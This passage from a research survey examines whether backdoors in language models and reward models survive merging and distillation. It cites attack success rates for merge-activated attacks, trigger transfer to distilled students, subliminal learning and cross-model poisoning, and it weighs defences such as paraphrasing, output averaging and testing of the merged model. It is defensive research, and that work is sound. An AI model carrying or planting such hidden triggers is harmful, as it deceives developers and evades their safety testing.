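With one merging method, attack success stayed at 100% as clean models were added, raising the total from two to six, whereas Arora and colleagues found a steady decline. The merged model's accuracy was also close to that of a merge without an attack. It scored 74.4% rather than 77.8% on the sentence-comparison task, and the gap was at most one percentage point on the other two tasks.

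Attack success still depended on the trigger. It was 100% for a rare word, about 87% for a whole sentence, about 78% for a grammatical pattern and about 54% for a single character. All of these rates would be serious in a deployed model, but the differences suggest that some triggers survive better than others.

Yuan and colleagues then tested three defences:

- Paraphrasing every input with another language model reduced attack success from 100% to 38–45%, because the rewriting often removed the trigger. Accuracy fell by up to two percentage points.
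- CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a reference model and replaces suspicious words. It stopped the fixed-word attack completely but lowered accuracy on hate-speech detection from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attacker's goal was to flip labels instead, attack success remained at 70–72%.
- Fine-tuning on 300 clean examples left attack success at 100%, and so did fine-tuning followed by pruning, which removes some of the network's connections.

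The last result suggests that combining merging with clean fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor that survives each method alone. But the dataset had only 300 examples, so the experiment is weak evidence about prolonged retraining.

An attacker who expects merging does not always succeed. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested a version of the two-word attack designed to counteract the clean model used in their merge, but their full repair still reduced attack success to 9–15%. Whether a prepared backdoor survives depends on the particular attack and repair, and no experiment has compared all the main attacks and merging defences under the same conditions.

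### Backdoors that appear only after merging

Testing each parent model before merging can miss a backdoor that appears only in the merged model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, demonstrated this with an attack called MergeBackdoor, which they tested on image models, BERT and larger language models using 12 datasets. Attack success was no better than random guessing in the separate models and close to 100% once they were merged. Even the best-informed detectors they tried found nothing wrong before merging.

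Dilution can't explain this result, because averaging trigger effects of zero would give zero. The result resembles the two-layer example in which one model detects the trigger but doesn't act on it, another would act on the detection but never makes it, and their average does both. That example shows only that such an outcome is possible, not that MergeBackdoor works the same way.

MergeBackdoor requires the attacker to control every model the developer merges, which limits the danger. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with an attack that tampers with only one chat model. The other models in the merge are clean, and the attacker does not need to know which ones the developer will choose.

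The tests used Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and 120 harmful requests. Before merging, the tampered models refused every request, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two clean models, they complied with 85.8–95.8% of the triggered requests. Results were similar for all three merging methods.

An adapted version of Merge Hijacking did much worse on the same models, reaching at most 47% after merging and failing completely on Qwen. Results from an attack that makes a model write one fixed word may therefore be a poor guide to how attacks with more complex goals perform.

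The merged Llama model also complied with 8–18% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for merges of only clean models. A developer might notice this increase in ordinary safety tests. The merged Qwen model refused every request without the trigger, so the same tests would show no increase.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also applied BEAT, a detector that looks for harmful inputs containing a trigger. For the tampered models before merging, BEAT gave a triggered input a higher suspicion score than an untriggered one 50–57% of the time, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the merged models, it did so 94–100% of the time. BEAT could recognise the attack, but there was nothing for it to detect until the models were merged.

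### Consequences for merged reward models

None of these experiments merged scalar reward models. Most of the triggers pushed a model towards a fixed label or output, which is closer to a bonus for "GOOD!" in a response than to the reversal that "SUDO" causes. A merged classifier with low attack success may still respond to the trigger enough to matter in reinforcement learning.

A developer who knows that one parent is clean can reasonably expect merging to weaken an ordinary backdoor, but not to remove it. With two equally weighted parents, about half of a trigger bonus should remain, much as merging undid only half of the backdoor's effect in the strongly poisoned pairwise judge. Adding more clean parents would weaken the backdoor further, and the experiments with different training lengths suggest that each should have trained at least as long as the suspect model. If the backdoor was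 designed to survive merging, even five clean parents may make no difference.

A developer with only one downloaded reward model could follow Chen, Sun and colleagues and use the original pre-trained model to train a clean reward model to merge with the downloaded one. This requires a trustworthy pre-trained model and some clean comparisons, but the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. The clean model could also help identify triggers, since a word may be one if inserting it changes the merged model's scores much more than the clean model's. If the clean model ranks responses as well as the merged model does, the developer would have no reason to keep the downloaded weights.

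Parent models of unknown origin are a harder case. If several carry ordinary backdoors with different triggers, the results for five poisoned classifiers suggest that merging will weaken all of them, though the merged model might have several weak backdoors in place of one strong one. Testing each parent separately gives little protection against an attack that appears only after merging, so the developer also has to test the merged model, and do so again after adding or replacing a parent.

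An output ensemble should not activate a backdoor that depends on merging, because each reward model keeps its own weights. No one has published an experiment that tests a merge-activated attack on a scalar reward model, so it is unclear how much risk an ensemble would avoid in return for its extra compute.

Merging offers the least protection when the parents share poisoned training data, because averaging preserves a trigger that every parent has learned. In the nearest test, Chen, Sun and colleagues merged two models that had the same backdoor, and attack success remained at 100%. The merged model was useless on clean text, so this is an extreme case, but nothing in the other experiments suggests a better outcome. Arora and colleagues' five poisoned parents are not a counterexample, because their triggers differed. A developer who suspects that a shared dataset is poisoned would do better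 to add parents trained on comparisons from other sources than to average in more models trained on the same data, even if the other sources might contain their own backdoors.

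## Distillation experiments and whether a student inherits the trigger

Distillation can discard all of a suspect model's weights and keep only its scores, whereas merging keeps part of the weights. The toy reward model predicts that a student will not learn the backdoor if it starts from clean weights and never sees the trigger. Results from language models are mostly consistent with this prediction when the student learns from text the teacher wrote. However, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities have sometimes inherited the backdoor anyway, and a small amount of triggered text in the transfer data greatly raises the risk. The evidence comes from image classifiers and language models because no one appears to have published a distillation test on a backdoored reward model or judge.

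### How triggered text reaches the student

A developer can train the student directly on the teacher's scores. In *Z-Reward* (2026), the teacher writes out its reasoning and then assigns a probability to each possible score. The student learns to reproduce these probabilities without the reasoning, and its reward is the mean score under the probabilities it predicts. Such a student is trained on the trigger only if the texts the developer chose for scoring contain it.

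Alternatively, the teacher labels comparisons and the student trains on them with the usual loss, as *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes. The risk then depends on where the responses come from. *RM-Distiller* (2026) takes them from a pool of four public language models, which would hardly ever write "SUDO" but might well write "GOOD!". *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) trains the reward model mainly on responses from the language model that it will later reward. If that language model had already trained against a backdoored teacher, many of its responses might contain the trigger.

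The language model does not write the prompts, so a prompt trigger has to come from elsewhere, such as a public dataset that the attacker contributed to.

A student built from some of the teacher's layers may start with part of the backdoor even if the transfer data are clean.

### Image classifiers

Researchers first proposed distillation as a repair for image classifiers. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean images and use this copy as the teacher. The original backdoored network is the student. It trains on the same images with the loss

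loss = classification loss + β × distance between attention maps

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. Li and colleagues compute it by adding up the squared activations at each position, and they compare the two networks' maps at three depths. The number β sets how much weight this comparison gets.

They tested the method on six attacks, using 5% of the clean training images. The table shows averages in percent.

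| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 83.5 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.4 | 80.6 |
| Pruning, then clean fine-tuning | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 7.2 | 80.8 |

The most resistant attack still succeeded 19.6% of the time. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the attack success that remains after the method "non-negligible" and reports lower rates with a more elaborate comparison of the maps.

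These results are weak evidence about distilling a backdoored reward model into a new one, because the backdoored network is the student here. The procedure is closer to clean fine-tuning with extra guidance. Li and colleagues also used a high initial learning rate of 0.1 and cropped, flipped and masked the images. They suggest that the black edges this created may have resembled one of the triggers, in which case the network saw something like the trigger with correct labels. Clean text comparisons do not accidentally expose a reward model to its trigger in this way.

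Experiments that use the backdoored classifier as the teacher are more relevant. *INK* (2023) reports that four standard backdoors mostly failed to reach the student in four kinds of distillation. The paper's own attack uses a feature that already occurs in clean natural images, so the teacher acts as a "poisoned labeler". The attack's success rate was about as high in the student as in the teacher, or higher.

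Attackers can also design a trigger to survive distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) as an early example, in which the attacker develops the attack using stand-in student models. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the exact transfer data.

*BackWeak* (2025) questions many reported cases of students inheriting a backdoor. Some of the triggers distort the input so strongly that they fool even clean classifiers, so a student may respond to them without having inherited anything. Testing the same trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher would show whether the response depends on the teacher's backdoor.

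A student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) planted one through the transfer data alone, using altered images that a clean teacher already assigned to the attacker's chosen class. A clean reward model that happens to give higher scores to responses containing praise might mislabel comparisons in a similar way.

### Language models distilled on clean text

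De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used Alpaca, a public set of instructions, to train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. One teacher was the language model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned with "SUDO". It complied with 93.3% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and its student complied with 2.0%. The other five teachers had success rates of 10–37%, and none of their students exceeded 6%.

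This is encouraging, though the student's own safety training probably helped, because the backdoor required the student to do something it had learned to refuse. A reward model has no comparable resistance to scoring a word too highly.

Backdoors passed to students much more easily when the trigger was a combination of common words. The transfer data rarely contained the full combination, but it did contain the individual words, and each one slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities towards the attacker's output. In one test, the trigger made the model answer in French. A Llama 2 student did so for 62.8% of triggered prompts and 1.9% of others, compared with 89.8% and 4.1% for its teacher. A Mistral student of the same teacher reached 68.6% on triggered prompts, so the backdoor could transfer even when student and teacher had different origins. De Muri and colleagues also removed every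 example containing one of the words, and the transfer grew stronger as they gradually put the examples back.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares training a student on the teacher's sampled text with training it to match the teacher's probabilities. The backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests when they contained the trigger, again a combination of common words. Each student trained on 3,000 questions and answers with no deliberate backdoor examples. The table shows the percentage of requests containing the trigger that each model refused.

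| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before distillation | After training on sampled text | After matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 1.7B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 0.6B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma, 4B to 4B | 100.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, 4B to 2B | 100.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The Gemma 4B student refused 85.5% of triggered prompts but only 4% of the same prompts without the trigger, so ordinary testing would have revealed little wrong. Even a rare made-up word produced refusals in 41.5% of cases in this student, which conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' results for rare triggers. The results may differ because the behaviour here is refusal, which safety training does not oppose. Most of Mansurov and colleagues' results also come from a single training run.

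How refusals are counted also matters. The students rarely repeated the teacher's fixed sentence, and a search for that exact sentence would have given 0% for every one of them. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer to Qwen, Llama or Gemma students when the transfer data contained no triggered prompts, but it counted only exact copies of the target refusal, so it might have missed refusals in other words.

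For reward models, training a student on the teacher's scores is riskier than training it on labelled comparisons. Scores preserve the size of the teacher's preference, whereas labelled comparisons discard it, as sampled text does. These percentages probably overstate the danger for reward models, because a scalar reward model gives one number for a whole response, while the language-model student in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment matched up to 1,000 values at every position in the text.

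### Transfer data that contain the trigger

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on backdoored teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 (5%) of which contained the trigger string "tq". To check whether the students had learned this particular string, the researchers tested six other two-letter strings. The table covers the experiments with the trigger at the end of the prompt. All figures are percentages, and clean accuracy is the score on a general-knowledge test.

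| Family | Teacher refuses, trigger | Student refuses, trigger | Student refuses, other strings | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 0.5B | 99.5 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 57.0 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | 100.0 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 57.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 99.7 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 56.9 | 38.0 |

The students lost accuracy mainly because they were smaller. Gemma students scored the same whether or not their data included triggered prompts. When the trigger appeared at random positions instead, its success rate in the students fell to 16% for Qwen, 47% for Llama and 79% for Gemma.

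In the Qwen family, 60 triggered prompts were too few to transfer the backdoor whose trigger comes at the end of the prompt, but 150 were enough. The experiment does not show whether the number of triggered prompts or their percentage of the transfer set matters, so the risk from a rare trigger in a very large set remains unclear.

As a control, the researchers trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, pairing the clean ones with human answers and the triggered ones with the fixed refusal. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, but the Qwen student learned it only with one. Triggered transfer data therefore behave much like ordinary poisoned data. In reward-model distillation, the backdoored teacher would supply the wrong labels, so the attacker would only need to get the trigger into the texts.

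The position of the trigger in the transfer data also determined where in a prompt it worked on the student. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts responded to it in the middle in 44–89% of cases. Their students responded to it in the middle in only 10–14% of cases, but at the end in 85–88%. A developer who tested the student only with the trigger in the middle would underestimate the backdoor.

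Distillation can be even riskier when the student writes the responses during training and the teacher supplies probabilities for them. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with three that use fixed responses. When 2% of prompts contained the trigger, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time in a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, compared with 53–62% for the other methods. The student also gave harmful responses to 15.8% of prompts without the trigger. Across several pairs of models, the attack succeeded 32–72% of the time when triggered prompts made up only 0.5% of the data.

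Discarding the student's harmful responses during training did not prevent it from inheriting the trigger, because the teacher's probabilities for the remaining text still differed when the trigger was present. Fu and colleagues then replaced the teacher's outputs for the triggered and clean versions of a prompt with their average. After this change, the student behaved nearly the same way on triggered and clean prompts.

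A developer who knew a response trigger could likewise average each response's rewards with and without it, so the student would have no bonus to learn. This would not work well for "SUDO", because a margin of 2 and its reversal, −2, average to zero, and the student would learn no preference from those pairs.

Testing the teacher may also be a poor way to predict how badly the student will behave. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that planted biases, such as advertisements and phishing links, appeared 6 to 29 times as often in students as in their teachers on unseen tasks. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen teacher complied with 4.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, but its student complied with 45.3%. Distillation itself may explain some of the increase, since even students of a clean Llama 3 teacher complied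 with about 10%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) raised a different concern, that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

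1. Instruct a language model to love a particular animal, such as owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard answers that contain anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these answers. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy on numbers from the model without the instruction, as a control.
5. Ask both copies for their favourite animal.

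They confirmed the effect for several animals and extended the test to people. In their strongest example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

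The original paper includes a theorem that helps explain the effect. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The argument is short for a scalar reward model. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and g(z) the gradient of the reward for a text z. The teacher's reward for z is then higher than the student's by about g(z) · Δ. One step on the squared difference, with step size η, moves the student by

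δ = η × sum over texts of [g(z) · Δ] g(z)

and therefore

δ · Δ = η × sum over texts of [g(z) · Δ]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if the two models agree on every text, does not move. If the two models start from different parameters, the differences in reward no longer depend only on Δ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Experiments disagree about how much the shared start matters in practice. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model to count letters and found that its skill passed to a copy of the same base model but not to a model from another family. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures. It also found transfer when all weights were trainable, which counts against the claim in the title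 of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). (LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.)

### Whether such a trait can stand in for a backdoor

A love of owls can affect a model's output on any input, whereas an attacker designs a backdoor to leave outputs unchanged when the trigger is absent. This difference matters because, by the theorem, if g(z) · Δ is zero for every clean text, δ is also zero and the student inherits nothing.

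Real backdoors usually change the rewards of clean texts slightly, and a student can learn the trigger from several of these small changes together. Suppose a reward model has two parameters, the second of which is the trigger's bonus. The teacher has moved by Δ = (0, 4), so its bonus is 4. For a clean text with the gradient (1, 0.1), the teacher's reward is 0.4 too high. A student that trains on this text until it matches the teacher gains a bonus of only about 0.04. But if it also trains on a text with the gradient (1, −0.1), where the teacher's reward is 0.4 too low, it can match both rewards only by learning the full bonus of 4. It learns the bonus a hundred times more slowly than the first parameter, so short training would transfer little of it.

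Dubiński and colleagues tested whether students inherit a trigger from Qwen3.5 teachers backdoored to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The teachers did so for 95.5% of such prompts. Three students learned to match their teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences. They then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, with individual rates from 15% to 39%, and for none of the other prompts. A student trained on sampled numbers instead of probabilities needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%.

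The experiment shows that a backdoor can pass through clean, unrelated data, but the conditions favoured transfer. In the main experiment, the researchers used only the half of the answers most characteristic of the backdoored teacher and trained only the attention layers, a restriction that strengthened the effect in their other tests.

Mansurov and colleagues compared a broad trait and a backdoor more directly. Training on sampled numbers from a teacher that had been trained for a science test raised a small Qwen student's score from 50.0% to 56.3%, while numbers from a clean teacher lowered it to 47.4%. Sampled numbers from the backdoored teachers did not transfer the refusals. Experiments that use an always-present trait in place of a backdoor will therefore usually overstate the risk.

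A student can also pick up a trait from scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model write numbers or invented words, then trained it on scores from a judge model that preferred one animal. The language model's preference shifted towards that animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. They used no trigger, and the student was a language model rather than a new reward model.

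Starting a reward-model student from a different base model should reduce this accidental transfer, but it may not stop a deliberate attack. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that carefully selected comparisons can pass traits such as flattery to several different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a poisoning attack that works across models and can plant behaviour triggered by a password. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or change the data, including one that paraphrased every example. A developer who lets a stranger supply the transfer data could therefore end up with a backdoored student even after checking every text for the trigger.
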